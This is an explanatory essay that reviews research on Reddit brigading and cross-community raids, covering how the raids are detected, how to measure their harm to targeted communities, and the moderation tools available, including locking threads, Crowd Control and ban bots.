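Members of one community may also make themselves unwelcome in another for months without anyone posting a link. *Extracting Inter-Community Conflicts in Reddit* (Datta and Adar, 2019) looks for this pattern in all of Reddit's public comments from 2016, about 743 million. Its method depends on how each community responds to a person's comments.

Datta and Adar count a comment as upvoted if it has more up votes than down votes, and as downvoted if it has more down votes. A subreddit where a person commented more than ten times during the year is that person's "social home" if more of their comments there were upvoted than downvoted, and their "anti-social home" if more were downvoted. Someone with at least one home of each kind is a "controversial author". Datta and Adar found 23,409 of these, about 2% of the people who wrote more than 100 comments that year.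 Most did not troll widely, since 82% had only one anti-social home.

Datta and Adar record a conflict from subreddit A to subreddit B if enough people have a social home in A, where they are popular, and an anti-social home in B, where they are unpopular. The conflict's intensity is the number of these people divided by the number who comment regularly in both subreddits. Suppose 200 people comment regularly in both the cycling and the drivers' subreddits, and 12 of them are popular among the cyclists but unpopular among the drivers. The intensity of the conflict from the cycling subreddit to the drivers' subreddit is 12 / 200 = 6%.

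Some users will be unpopular by chance, especially in a subreddit where people vote harshly. Datta and Adar therefore simulated each shared user's comments by drawing at random from the target's overall mix of upvoted, downvoted and neutral comments. They repeated this 30 times and kept a conflict only if the real number of unpopular visitors was more than three standard deviations above the simulated average. If the simulations for the drivers' subreddit averaged 4 unpopular visitors with a standard deviation of 2, the conflict would need more than 10 to be kept, and the real 12 would be enough.

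The resulting network has 11,768 directed conflicts among 746 of the roughly 76,000 subreddits active that year. In 77.2% of cases, a conflict in one direction came with one in the other. The median intensity was only 1.70%. The highest was 85.71%, from r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, to r/PanicHistory, but that figure represents six of the only seven regulars the two subreddits had in common.

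The test guards against bad luck but not against other explanations. People who hold a minority view in B may have found a friendlier place in A, and Datta and Adar accept that A might be a "refuge for social outcasts". A third community can also produce a false link. In their example, a subreddit about a computer game appears to be in conflict with a feminist subreddit, but the real conflict is between the feminist subreddit and an anti-feminist one to which many of the players also belong.

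Brigading can reverse the apparent direction of a conflict. If raiders from A downvote the comments of B's regulars often enough, those regulars will seem to have an anti-social home in their own subreddit. The records contain each comment's score but not who voted, so Datta and Adar could not separate the votes of B's members from those of the raiders. They rely on sums over many comments to reduce this effect, which seems reasonable for an occasional raid but less so for a persistent one.

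Datta and Adar's results also do little to support or undermine Kumar and colleagues' count, because the two studies mostly cover different people. Kumar and colleagues exclude anyone who recently commented in both communities, while Datta and Adar require more than ten comments in each. An angry visitor who leaves only two comments can therefore appear only in Kumar and colleagues' study, while someone who has argued in the target community every week for a year can appear only in Datta and Adar's.

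### Matching the timing of comments

Neither approach works if the source community has no accounts. On the discussion site 4chan, people post anonymously and there is no membership list. In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016) studied raids from its "Politically Incorrect" board, /pol/, on the comment sections of YouTube videos. They collected ordinary links to 19,568 videos from 10,809 /pol/ threads and compared the timing of comments on YouTube with the timing of posts on /pol/. They did not search for explicit calls for a raid because those could get users banned from 4chan.

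If people watch a video, insult its maker and then return to the thread to boast about it, the two sets of comments should rise and fall together. To measure this, Hine and colleagues took the time difference between every post in the thread and every comment under the video, and found the difference that came up most often. Suppose people post on /pol/ at minutes 0, 10 and 25, and comments appear on YouTube at minutes 2, 12 and 27. There are nine differences, of which three are 2 minutes and the other six are all different, so the estimated lag is 2 minutes. (With real data they smoothed the differences before looking for the peak.)

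For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the /pol/ thread was active. Videos tended to receive more comments containing hate words when the lag between the thread and the comments was closer to zero. The same YouTube accounts also commented on several closely synchronized videos, as expected if a group of regular raiders were moving from video to video.

This is good evidence that raids happened, but weaker evidence that a particular video was raided. A presidential debate could fill both the thread and the comment section with angry people at the same time, even if none of them went from one to the other. Hine and colleagues say they do not claim to be able to classify raids.

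In *You Know What to Do* (2018), Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues treated a YouTube video as raided if the lag between activity in the /pol/ thread and the video's comments was under a day and the video received more than 10⁻⁴ hateful comments per second, or about one every 2.8 hours. This gave them 428 raided videos, which they also checked by hand. They then trained a system to predict raids from a video's title, thumbnail, speech and other features, and reached an AUC of up to 0.94. That is much better than the 0.76 for Reddit, but the task was easier. Most of the comparison videos came from YouTube's popular videos, where common words in the titles and tags included "music" and "love", so part of the task was to recognize the political subjects that interest /pol/. The system's main advantage is that it can make a prediction when someone uploads the video, before any raider has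 seen it.

A target also benefits from knowing where its visitors came from. Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues (2023), in *TUBERAIDER*, tried to trace raids on YouTube to /pol/, r/The_Donald or a group of subreddits for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. They looked for a peak in comments after someone posted the link, and compared the vocabulary of those comments with each community's slang. Vocabulary alone identified the source for 85% of the incel videos but only 25% of those from /pol/, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. With adjustments for timing and the number of comments, the full system was right more than 75% of the time. Its task was still simpler than a moderator's, because the researchers used videos linked in only one of the communities and the system had three answers to choose from. (Even a correct answer identifies where a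 raid came from, not who should answer for it.)

### What public records leave out

The largest gap in the data is votes. Kumar and colleagues and Hine and colleagues count only comments, and Datta and Adar have scores but not who voted. A downvote brigade may reduce the number of comments. Coppola (2020), in *DimensionRank*, a paper announcing a search product, describes how outsiders can vote a new post down so quickly that the community's members never see it. A detector that relies on a surge of comments would miss such an attack.

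Public archives don't include users' reports to moderators or the company, so a crowd that reports a target's posts in bulk leaves no public trace except, perhaps, some missing posts. Archives also omit plans made in private chats. If forty people agree on a Discord server to comment on a Reddit thread, the archive will contain their comments but no cross-link that could help researchers detect the attack.

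A screenshot has the same effect. If the cyclist posts a picture of the drivers' thread, the post would not appear among the 137,113 cross-links. Hine and colleagues' method also needs a link, to identify which video a /pol/ thread is about. Datta and Adar's method doesn't need one, but it would detect the visitors only if they kept coming back all year.

Moderation removes evidence. Datta and Adar could not include deleted comments, and they note that r/The_Donald banned thousands of people, who formed their own subreddit, r/BannedFromThe_Donald. People who are banned quickly may never write the ten comments needed to appear in the network, so a community with strict moderators can look more peaceful than it is. People who keep a separate account for misbehaving also go undetected, because the two accounts look like different people.

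Reddit the company can fill several of these gaps. It has to know which account cast each vote to prevent people from voting twice, and a website can normally record which page a visitor came from. An administrator could therefore count how many of the accounts that voted in the drivers' thread had opened the cyclist's post in the previous hour. This would work whether the post contained a screenshot or a link, and would be far more direct than estimating an excess of comments. The company can also see reports, deleted material and signs that two accounts share a device.

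A platform can't see a plan made on another service. If users organize on Discord to vote on a Reddit thread, Discord has the conversation and Reddit has the votes, and neither can match the two unless they share information.

### Recent work on coordinated accounts

Much recent research addresses a related problem, detecting many accounts that act together to promote a message. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists the signals researchers use, including identical text, similar posting times, coordinated replies to prominent people, and likes that accounts later withdraw to hide their traces. It describes coordination as a way for one entity to direct many accounts. In brigading, each person decides to join in, so methods designed for accounts under a single controller may not work for it.

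*Cross-Subreddit Behavior as Open-Source Indicators of Coordinated Influence* (2025) examined people who post in both r/Sino and r/China, two subreddits with opposing views of China. It flagged some of them as possible participants in an influence campaign because their language and behaviour differed from those of other Reddit users. It offers the flags only as weak labels for training future classifiers. That caution is sensible because someone who enjoys arguing about China would also post in both subreddits.

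For moderators, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) is more practical. It studies toxicity in communities for otome games, which are romance stories made mainly for women, and proposes warning signs that should prompt a human to take a look:

- posts within a six-hour window that closely resemble one another
- a share of posts from accounts under 30 days old that is more than twice the usual level
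- a rapid hourly increase in toxic posts
- more than 70% of toxic posts aimed at one group

The proposal derives these from 191 clusters of posts that may have been coordinated, so they still need to be tested as alarms. The first two would probably miss a typical Reddit brigade, whose members have old accounts and write their own insults.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) contains the most serious warning about this line of work. Researchers commonly link accounts that act alike and then look for a tightly connected group. Iannucci and colleagues tested this approach on 26 past information operations whose accounts were already known. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, such as by replying to the same post, they measured the time between the accounts' actions. They then redrew the timings at random 100 times to see how often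 chance would produce gaps as short.

Whether accounts look coordinated depends on how one defines chance. If the random times used for comparison ignore the fact that people sleep at night, two strangers in the same time zone will look coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions of chance. The table gives the share of cases (an operation combined with one type of activity) in which their theory predicts easy detection, and how well the accounts they found matched the real operation (1 is a perfect match).

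| What the random times preserve | Detection predicted easy | Median match |
|---|---|---|
| The period covered by that type of activity | 84% | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's daily and weekly habits | 54% | 0.24 |
| The times when everyone acted on the same item | 36% | 0.18 |

The stricter versions flag fewer innocent people but also miss much of the real coordination. This is a particular problem for brigading, because a brigade is a rush of replies to one post, which the strictest version treats as normal popularity. If most of the commenters are raiders, their arrival times become the standard for what is normal.

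They also found an unusually dense group almost everywhere they looked, whether or not it was the operation. Under the loosest version, 25 cases were hard according to their theory. One of their search methods found a significantly dense group in 22 of these, but the group matched the operation better than chance in only 4. A moderator who sees a chart of twenty accounts that always seem to appear together should therefore be slow to conclude that their owners planned it.

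Small raids in large communities are hard to find for a mathematical reason as well. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair a score that averages 0 for independent accounts and increases as their timing becomes more suspicious. For a group of k accounts among n, where k is smaller than about √(2n), the better of their two fast tests works if the group's average score is above

√n / (k − 1).

With 21 raiders among 10,000 accounts, the threshold is 100 / 20 = 5. Two accounts that meet in only one thread can score at most 3.62 in this set-up, so a single visit by 21 people could not reach it. With 101 raiders, the threshold falls to 1, which a single visit could reach. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that every pair of accounts has acted on something in common, and the threshold is lower when many pairs have not.

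Language models also make detection harder, because one person can use them to run many accounts that never repeat a sentence. The closest thing to a field study is *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which covers 11,874 agents and 101,500 comments over 30 days on Moltbook, a social network whose accounts belong to AI agents. Mukherjee and colleagues recorded a coordination episode whenever a minimum number of agents commented or voted on the same item within a short time of each other, and 98.33% of the episodes lasted less than a day. Posts with these episodes received about six times as much early interaction as similar posts without them.

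The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because posts qualify by attracting a burst of activity soon after they appear and so are bound to have more early interaction than other posts. Nobody has confirmed which episodes were attempts at manipulation, and Mukherjee and colleagues stress that coordination can be benign. Agents that check the site on the same schedule would also arrive together without planning to.

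## Measuring what an attack does to its target

An administrator who knows that members of a cycling subreddit raided a drivers' subreddit still has to judge how much harm they did. A busy forum gets some rude comments every evening, so as well as counting them, she needs to estimate what the evening of the raid would have been like without it.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the effects on targets of the 1,809 hostile mobilizations they identified. Their figures all describe Reddit before 2018, under older sitewide rules, and current figures could be quite different.

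### Where attacks come from

Fewer than 1% of source communities started 74% of the negative mobilizations, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Some concentration was inevitable because there were only 1,809 attacks and about 36,000 communities. Even if no community had started more than one attack, 1% of communities would have accounted for about 20% of the total. That makes 20% a better baseline than 1%, and 74% is still far above it.

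The 0.1% is the more useful group for an administrator. It contains at most 36 communities, which a small team could monitor, and together they started nearly 700 attacks, or roughly one per community every two months.

Large communities tend to rank high in counts of attacks because they produce more posts of every kind. Datta and Adar, who inferred conflicts from votes, found that larger subreddits were in conflict with more subreddits but that their conflicts were less intense on average. In 2016, r/politics was the source of conflicts with 542 other subreddits, more than any other community, but their average intensity was only about 1.9%. The 260 conflicts from r/The_Donald averaged about 6.8%. Counting attacks shows where most of them start, but an administrator who wants to know which communities behave unusually badly should allow for size.

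Conflicting communities usually discuss similar topics, as r/mensrights and r/againstmensrights do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the two communities' posts averaged 0.51 for mobilizations and 0.34 for random pairs. Neutral mobilizations also tended to connect similar communities, so a shared subject may explain why people visit another community without explaining the conflict.

### Who posts the link and who follows it

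People who posted hostile cross-links were about 10% more active in the source community than randomly chosen members. Those whose links mobilized others were more active than those whose links did not. Hostile wording seems to have mattered less than activity in whether a link mobilized people. About 8% of all cross-links were hostile, as were about 8% of those that mobilized people, although a weak classifier could have hidden a difference.

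The people who followed the links were less attached to the source community. Kumar and colleagues compared each attacker with a member of the same community who had written a similar number of comments in the previous 30 days but had not joined the attack. They matched defenders in the same way.

| | Share of past comments in own community | Same share for comparison members | Past use of anger words, relative to comparison members |
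|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 17% | 30% | 1.2 times |
| Defenders | 19% | 27% | 2.2 times |

They connect the first row to psychological research in which people on the edge of a group publicly insult outsiders to improve their standing within it. A simpler explanation is that someone who already comments in many communities is more likely to comment in another, whether or not they are angry. Comparing attackers with people who followed neutral links would help separate the two explanations.

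The second row shows that the defenders also had a history of angry comments, so the visitors may not be to blame for all of the hostility. A thread that attracts the target's most irritable regulars might have turned unpleasant without the visitors.

### Anger and deleted comments

To measure conduct in the attacked threads, they again compared each one with a matched thread from the same community. Anger words were 44% more common in the attacked threads, and the deletion rate was 20.5%, against 0.8% in the matched threads. This rate most naturally means the share of comments that moderators removed, though the paper's wording could also mean the share of threads that lost a comment. Neutral mobilizations brought no significant change in deletions, so the arrival of visitors alone does not explain the difference.

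The matching accounts for several other explanations. Strict moderators on r/Documentaries, or bad tempers across Reddit on the night of an election, would affect both threads.

But the matching doesn't control for the subject of the thread. The r/conspiracy post linked to an argument about the attacks of 11 September, while the nearest other post in r/Documentaries might have been about wildlife. People who post hostile links choose threads that annoy them, and these threads probably annoy other people too. Some of the anger and deletions would have happened without the link.

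The same data could provide a better comparison. If 8% of the 137,113 cross-links were hostile, there were about 11,000 hostile links, and roughly 9,000 of them did not mobilize anyone by the study's test. The threads behind those 9,000 links had also annoyed somebody. If moderators deleted far more comments in the threads that drew a crowd than in these, that would be much stronger evidence against the visitors.

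Deletion counts also partly measure how the moderators react. Suppose cyclists leave 20 comments in the drivers' thread, 5 of them abusive. Moderators might remove only those 5 if they don't realize that a raid is under way, but all 20 if they do, along with a dozen angry replies from their own members. The count would then be 32 instead of 5, although the cyclists behaved identically. By this measure, the same attack looks worse in a community with attentive moderators than in one with no moderators on duty.

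It can also be unclear who deleted a comment. In *The anatomy of Reddit*, a survey of research on the site, Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne (2018) explain that Reddit's data now distinguish comments deleted by users from those removed by moderators, but that it is uncertain whether they did so in earlier years. If that uncertainty extends to 2014–2017, the 20.5% may include some comments that users deleted themselves.

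The anger figure probably has the opposite bias. Moderators presumably remove the angriest comments first, so if the archive lacked the text of those comments, the real increase was more than 44%.

### Who replies to whom

A thread full of angry comments could contain two crowds shouting at each other or two crowds complaining separately. To find out which was more common, Kumar and colleagues mapped who replied to whom and adapted PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by following the links between them. The attacker version works as follows:

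1. Start with a random attacker.
2. Move to someone that person replied to, favouring people they replied to more often.
3. Continue from there, but with a 25% chance at each step of jumping back to a random attacker.

A person's score is the share of time this walk spends on them. The defender version is the same, except that the walk starts from defenders and jumps back to them.

For example, suppose two cyclists each reply to Ann, a regular in the drivers' subreddit who replies to nobody. Ben, another regular, also replies to Ann, but nobody replies to him. If the attacker walk jumps back to a cyclist whenever it reaches someone who has replied to nobody, it spends 43% of its time on Ann and 57% on the two cyclists together. Ben scores zero because no chain of replies leads from a cyclist to him.

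In the real threads, attackers had higher attacker scores and defenders had higher defender scores, which means people mostly talked to their own side. In direct replies alone, attackers interacted with one another twice as much as with defenders, and defenders interacted with one another 20 times as much as with attackers.

The multiple of 20 may overstate the separation, because defenders may have had more defenders to talk to. If both multiples describe the same set of exchanges, then out of every 23 exchanges, 20 were between defenders, 2 were between attackers and 1 was between the two sides. If people had replied without regard to sides, and each side had been as active as it actually was, between 4 and 5 of the 23 would have been between the two sides, so the difference in numbers does not fully explain the separation.

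Contact between attackers and defenders was very uneven. About 83% of defenders had an attacker score of zero, while 1.14% had a score at least ten times the average across both groups. Kumar and colleagues describe this as attackers "ganging up" on a few defenders. Attackers also used anger words about a third more often when replying to defenders than to one another.

"Ganging up" implies that attackers chose their victims, which the scores can't show. People whose comments appear more prominently will get more replies from everyone, because readers see those comments first. It would be useful to know whether defenders' replies to one another were just as uneven.

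An average can hide most of the harm an attack does. If a hundred people comment in a thread and one of them gets forty furious replies while the rest get none, the average is 0.4 furious replies per person. An administrator should therefore look at the person who received the most abuse as well as at the thread as a whole.

### The month after an attack

Kumar and colleagues also compared both groups' activity in the 30 days before and after each attack. Afterward, attackers made a larger share of their comments in the target community and defenders made a smaller share. The researchers call this "colonization". They again used matched members who had stayed out of the thread as the baseline.

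The increase in the attackers' activity in the target community was almost inevitable, because source members by definition had no recent comments there and so the attackers started at about zero. The matched members also started at zero, which makes the comparison fairer, but people who have commented somewhere once are more likely to go back, whatever first brought them there. Visitors who followed neutral links also became more active in the target community, and in their case the paper calls the increase "immigration".

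The defenders' decline is better evidence of harm. The comparison with matched members should account for ordinary loss of interest. Target members who commented during neutral mobilizations showed no significant change. There were 20,266 of these mobilizations, about eleven times as many as the hostile ones, so a similar decline would probably have been detected.

This still doesn't prove that the attackers drove the defenders away. A bitter argument about the attacks of 11 September could put people off a community even if everyone involved was a regular. The measure is also the share of a person's comments that they write in the community, so it can fall even if they comment there as often as before. If a driver wrote 30 of her 100 comments in the drivers' subreddit before the raid and 30 of her 120 comments there afterwards, her share fell from 30% to 25%.

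The paper goes too far when it concludes that badly behaved users "come to dominate the target community". It measured changes in individuals' habits, not the make-up of the community. If a dozen cyclists each start leaving two comments a month in a drivers' subreddit that gets 5,000 a month, they are writing about 0.5% of its comments, which might annoy the drivers but is too small a share to dominate the subreddit.

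### Votes, reports and moderators' time

Some raids do most of their damage through votes rather than comments. In *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment*, Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues (2024) studied 115 discussions from two forums where Reddit moderators ask for help. One moderator believed that two or three former members were persistently downvoting everything in their subreddit. Most posts on its main page had no upvotes or a negative score, which made the community look bad. A few people with a grudge aren't a brigade, but if three people can do this, a brigade of thirty could easily do the same.

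False reports take up moderators' time. Each one adds an item to the "modqueue", the list of content that a subreddit's moderators need to review. If a raid produces 300 false reports and each takes 20 seconds to dismiss, volunteer moderators lose 100 minutes, while real reports wait in the same queue.

Moderators can report the abuse to the company, but this creates more work. Reddit limits how quickly anyone can submit reports, including moderators dealing with a flood, so teams split the job among several people. Some moderators did not know whether they had to report every false report or could clear the queue without destroying evidence. Administrators told them to report a few examples and clear the rest. One moderator said Reddit had banned a colleague for reporting misuse of the report button, and was now nervous about using the button.

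This evidence shows that such harms happen but not how often, because people come to these forums with problems they couldn't solve themselves, and Tabassum and colleagues selected discussions about hate and harassment. Many of the culprits were individuals acting alone, and moderators had trouble telling them apart from brigades. One moderator complained that nobody, including the administrators, could define brigading clearly or say what would prove it.

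Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with better counts. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of moderators' labour, notes that only a subreddit's own moderators can see its log of moderation actions through Reddit's interface. The researchers contacted the moderator teams of 400 randomly chosen subreddits for their work on these logs. Even a complete log would omit the time moderators spend reading comments they decide to leave alone.

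Moderators who want to document a raid could compare their log for the evening of the raid with logs for the same evening in other weeks. They could also record how long the queue was and how many hours it took to clear. This would take little work and would give an administrator more definite evidence than a complaint that the team is overwhelmed.

### Hostility between communities in later studies

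Later researchers have measured hostility between communities in other ways, so their results help to test the general picture but cannot directly confirm the figures on deletions or colonization. In *Non-Polar Opposites*, Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues (2022) analysed 421 million comments from 918 political subreddits between 2006 and 2019. They sorted the subreddits into 16 clusters, such as pro-Trump, socialist and libertarian, and assigned each user a home cluster, the one where they commented most. They used an automated classifier to find toxic comments.

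In 13 of the 16 clusters, visitors were at least as toxic as the cluster's own members, which fits the idea that visitors make discussions more toxic. The worst relationships were more common between clusters on the same political side than between opposing sides. Efstratiou and colleagues looked for relationships in which at least 5.6% of the visitors' comments were toxic and users who spent more of their time in their home cluster were more likely to be toxic when they visited. They found 11 among the 50 possible relationships between clusters on the same side (22%) and 4 among the 60 between opposing sides (7%).

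Part of the explanation is that the hosts were not the targets. Two of the researchers read 400 toxic comments people left in clusters on their own political side. When they could identify a comment's target, it was the other political side in about 75% of cases on the left and 83% on the right.

Counting angry words does not show whom the anger is aimed at. A visitor from r/conspiracy might fill a thread in r/Documentaries with rage at the government but not at other users. The regulars could still find this tiresome, but it is a different harm from abuse, and software that scores only the words will often confuse the two.

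The study also casts some doubt on the idea that loosely attached members are the ones who cause trouble. In one relationship, users who spent nearly all their time in their home community were about 2.5 times as likely to be toxic as those who spent almost none there. But when pro-Trump users visited the left-wing cluster, those who spent nearly all their time at home were only 0.015 times as likely to be toxic. Efstratiou and colleagues suspect that left-wing moderators had removed many of the pro-Trump users' comments, so the second figure may reflect moderation more than the visitors' behavior.

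In *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026) studied 305,217 comments on six crises between the two countries, in ten communities that included r/india, r/pakistan and r/worldnews. They compared how the same 1,560 users commented inside and outside their usual group of communities, rather than matching visitors with similar people who stayed in their own communities. Each user had commented at least three times in both settings.

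Outside their home communities, the share of these users' comments that opposed the other side rose from 34.2% to 38.0%, while the share that contained abuse aimed at a person or group fell from 8.8% to 7.9%. This differs from the rise in anger that Kumar and colleagues found in attacked threads.

The two results can both be true, because Khare's users crossed over for many reasons, whereas the attackers had followed a hostile link. In a somewhat larger group of active users, fewer than a quarter of the comments outside the home group were in communities aligned with the opposing country. Most of the rest were in general-audience communities such as r/worldnews. The fall in abuse is also small enough that labelling errors could explain it, since two automated methods of identifying targeted abuse agreed only weakly.

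The study also found that about 49.4% of the comments active users left outside their home group scored below the median for the same subreddit and stage of the crisis. Khare and colleagues treat these low scores as a penalty, but the percentage is weak evidence that voters punished outsiders, because up to half of all comments can fall below a median anyway.

Users sympathetic to Pakistan had about twice the odds of a low score as civil users who leaned towards India, while hawkish supporters of India had about the same odds as the civil ones. Users who asked more questions were also more likely to get low scores. Voters seem to have cared more about which side people were on than about how politely they wrote, so administrators should be wary of treating a visitor's low scores as proof of bad behaviour.

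Public scores don't show who voted, so Khare and colleagues suggest that Reddit could share separate vote totals for a community's members and for everyone else.

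## What a targeted community can do for itself

Suppose the moderators of the drivers' subreddit notice the cyclists arriving while the thread about overtaking is still growing. They can report the raid to Reddit, but an administrator may not get to it that evening. Until then, they can use their own moderation tools, and will probably start with the quickest.

### Locking the thread

A moderator can lock a thread in a moment. Everyone can still read it, but only moderators can add comments. The moderator doesn't have to work out who is a raider, which helps when one volunteer is dealing with forty strangers commenting at once.

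Locking a thread shuts out the community's own members along with the visitors. If cyclists brigade a drivers' thread about overtaking and the moderators lock it, the person who asked the question gets no more answers, and the cyclists have succeeded if they wanted to end the conversation. Voting continues on a locked thread, so a downvote brigade can carry on, and angry visitors can move to another thread. Locking works much better against a brigade that lasts one evening than against a source community that links to a new thread every day.

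### Filtering people the community doesn't know

Reddit's Crowd Control is more selective. It collapses comments from people who "aren't yet trusted users" in a community, according to Reddit's description, quoted in OpenUserJS's *Reddit Comment Expander*. Readers have to click on a collapsed comment to see it. Moderators can also use Crowd Control to hold comments for review. Reddit recommends it when a community gets an unusually large influx of traffic.

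Crowd Control should catch many raiders because they often have no history in the target community, but newcomers have no history there either. A first-time commenter who has read the drivers' subreddit for three years may look just like a cyclist who arrived at noon. Since most links that bring visitors aren't hostile, a team that turned on Crowd Control for every such link would mostly collapse the comments of harmless guests.

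Collapsing is a mild response, so these mistakes do little harm. Readers can also easily undo it with Reddit Comment Expander, a browser script that opens collapsed comments automatically. Filtering is stronger but creates work for the moderators, whose queue may already be full of false reports. Neither addresses votes or hostile regulars who earned the community's trust long ago.

Some subreddits set a minimum account age or a minimum karma, the score an account builds up from other users' votes. These minimums work well against new accounts, but most members of an established subreddit would meet them. Reddit now also offers these subreddits a Reputation Filter, which it expects to help with spam and traffic.

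Reddit's older moderation tool, Automod, usually looks for particular words or patterns, so a raider who avoids slurs can get past it. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that Reddit's newer, optional Rules Hub uses language models to decide whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether the system removes suspected violations or flags them for review. Reddit had tested it in more than 700 communities by August 2026 and planned a wider release later that year.

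Rules Hub could reduce the harm from admitting strangers, because it would remove abusive comments and leave a polite cyclist's comment up. But a brigade can do damage without any single comment breaking a rule. If two hundred visitors each write "this is wrong", they drown out the drivers' conversation, yet a system that checks each comment separately would probably leave them all up.

### Closing the community

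If filters fail, moderators can let only approved people post. The harm from shutting out newcomers varies greatly between communities. A joke forum can probably go a week without new members, but a support group for people in crisis would turn away people who need immediate help.

Moderators may also want to make their threads harder for outsiders to find. Reddit's cross-posting feature lets a user share a post in another subreddit with a link back to the original. Switching it off (as Reddit has done for Jewish communities) removes the easiest way to send a crowd to a thread, though users can still paste a link or a screenshot. It also stops friendly communities from cross-posting, and their visitors might have become regulars.

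### Banning people for where else they comment

The most aggressive option is to ban people before they do anything wrong. A bot checks an account's public history and bans the account if it has taken part in a subreddit on the moderators' list. hive-protect, an app by the developer fsvreddit, can do this, or it can report, remove or comment on the account's content instead. Another tool, Saferbot, is billed as an "anti-brigade and anti-harassment bot" in an entry from Just Tech.

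The Daily Dot reports that r/JusticeServed and r/SailorMoon banned users for taking part in r/JoeRogan, a subreddit about the podcaster. According to the notice from r/JusticeServed, a bot had issued the ban and the user could appeal. About a year earlier, users had posted screenshots of permanent bans from r/entertainment for taking part in the Rogan subreddit or one about another podcaster, Tim Dillon.

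A bot that bans users based only on participation in a listed subreddit, such as r/JoeRogan, will ban people who went there to argue as well as its fans. It will miss people who read the subreddit without commenting and then vote in the targeted community, as well as anyone who opens a second account.

Datta and Adar's results suggest that membership in another community can be a poor predictor of trouble. In the median conflict they found, 1.7% of the regulars shared by two communities were popular in the first and unpopular in the second, so banning all the shared regulars would remove about 59 people for each one who fit that description. At the 6.8% average for r/The_Donald, it would remove about 15. These figures leave out people who come once to insult someone, so they don't give the error rate of a real ban list, but they are a reason for moderators to hesitate before banning people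 by membership.

Automatic bans also create a new spillover, because the target's moderators harm people who have no say in their decision. Suppose 2,000 people comment in the cycling subreddit and 20 of them joined the raid. If the drivers' moderators ban all 2,000, they keep out the 20 raiders but wrongly ban 1,980 other people. The moderators lose little, since most of those people have never posted among the drivers. But a cyclist who buys a car next year can't ask the drivers for advice, and the cycling subreddit might lose drivers who would have joined its discussions but now risk a ban at home.

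Automatic bans may also count against a user under Reddit's sitewide rules. Reddit's help page on those rules, *Disrupting Communities*, lists "being banned across several communities dealing with the same topics" as an example of what disruption might look like. Reddit doesn't say whether this includes automatic bans. If it does, someone whom three news subreddits banned for commenting on a podcast could look like someone who repeatedly disrupts communities.

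In 2018, Reddit told moderators in its guidelines to manage communities "as isolated communities". Read plainly, that forbids banning people from one subreddit because they belong to another. Yet Reddit's own developer platform now hosts hive-protect, a tool for making such bans.

The 2018 instruction was right about membership but too strict for brigading. The cyclist who wrote "go and vote this down" did so in the cycling subreddit and may never have commented in the drivers' subreddit. The drivers' moderators would lose their best evidence if they had to ignore everything outside their own subreddit. It seems fair for them to ban the cyclist, because the post was an attack on their community. Commenting in the same subreddit as the cyclist is much weaker grounds for a ban. A bot that flagged those commenters for a human to check would still give moderators most of the warning and would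 avoid most of the unfair bans.

### Answering the attackers or ignoring them

Ordinary members can't lock threads or ban anyone, but they have to decide whether to reply. The common advice is to ignore trolls, but according to some theories, direct contact can make groups less hostile.

To compare these approaches, Kumar and colleagues called a defence against a negative mobilization successful if the defenders became more active in the target community afterwards, relative to matched members, and unsuccessful if they became less active. They then compared the most successful tenth of defences with the least successful tenth, roughly 180 attacks in each group.

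In successful defences, defenders directed a larger share of their replies at attackers, and the two sides were more closely connected through replies. Measured by PageRank, attackers' average defender score was 0.052 in successful defences and 0.028 in unsuccessful ones. Defenders' average attacker score differed less, at 0.036 against 0.031. The number of defenders didn't differ significantly between successful and unsuccessful defences.

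Kumar and colleagues conclude that defenders do better when they engage attackers in "direct heated conversations", but the evidence for the "heated" part is weak. In successful defences, anger words made up about 1.7% of what defenders wrote to attackers and 1.5% of what attackers wrote back. In unsuccessful defences, the paper reports no significant difference between the sides. But the rates across all attacks were also 1.7% and 1.5%, so, to the precision reported, successful defenders were no angrier than defenders in general.

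The evidence that replying helps is better, but it has a more basic problem. People who care a lot about a community are more likely both to argue with intruders and to stay. If that explains the pattern, a moderator would gain nothing by persuading reluctant members to argue. (The replies can't account for the increase, because the researchers ignored comments within three days of the cross-link.) An experiment could settle the matter by encouraging replies in some raided threads and discouraging them in others, chosen at random.

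The paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between how successful a defence was and the share of defenders' replies that went to attackers. This does not measure how well replies predict the outcome of a single raid, because the researchers had smoothed the plotted curves with a moving average, which removes much of the variation between individual attacks. If each average covered 11 attacks with similar outcomes and independent random variation, a correlation of about 0.77 across individual attacks would be enough to produce 0.97. If each covered 100 attacks, 0.37 would be enough. The paper gives the width of the window only as "±5", so it is hard to tell which is closer.

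"Success" is also defined narrowly here, since a defender who stays to fight with cyclists every evening counts towards it even if the subreddit has become miserable. Attackers concentrate their replies on a few defenders, so a policy of answering back could make things worse for those people while the average improves. Moderators can reasonably let willing members reply, but this evidence doesn't justify asking anyone to.

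### Targets that built their own tools

On Twitch, a live video platform, the targets had no time to debate whether to reply. Each streamer's channel has a chat room beside the video, and from July to October 2021 attackers flooded many of these rooms with hateful messages. Han, Seering and colleagues recorded the chat of 9,664 channels for two weeks that September and found 60 of these "hate raids" on 57 channels (*Hate Raids on Twitch*, 2023). Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bot accounts, and in most raids all the messages arrived in under 16 seconds.

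These were largely bot attacks rather than brigading, but people worked together on Discord servers to organize some of them. The targets had the familiar problem of controlling only their own chat rooms.

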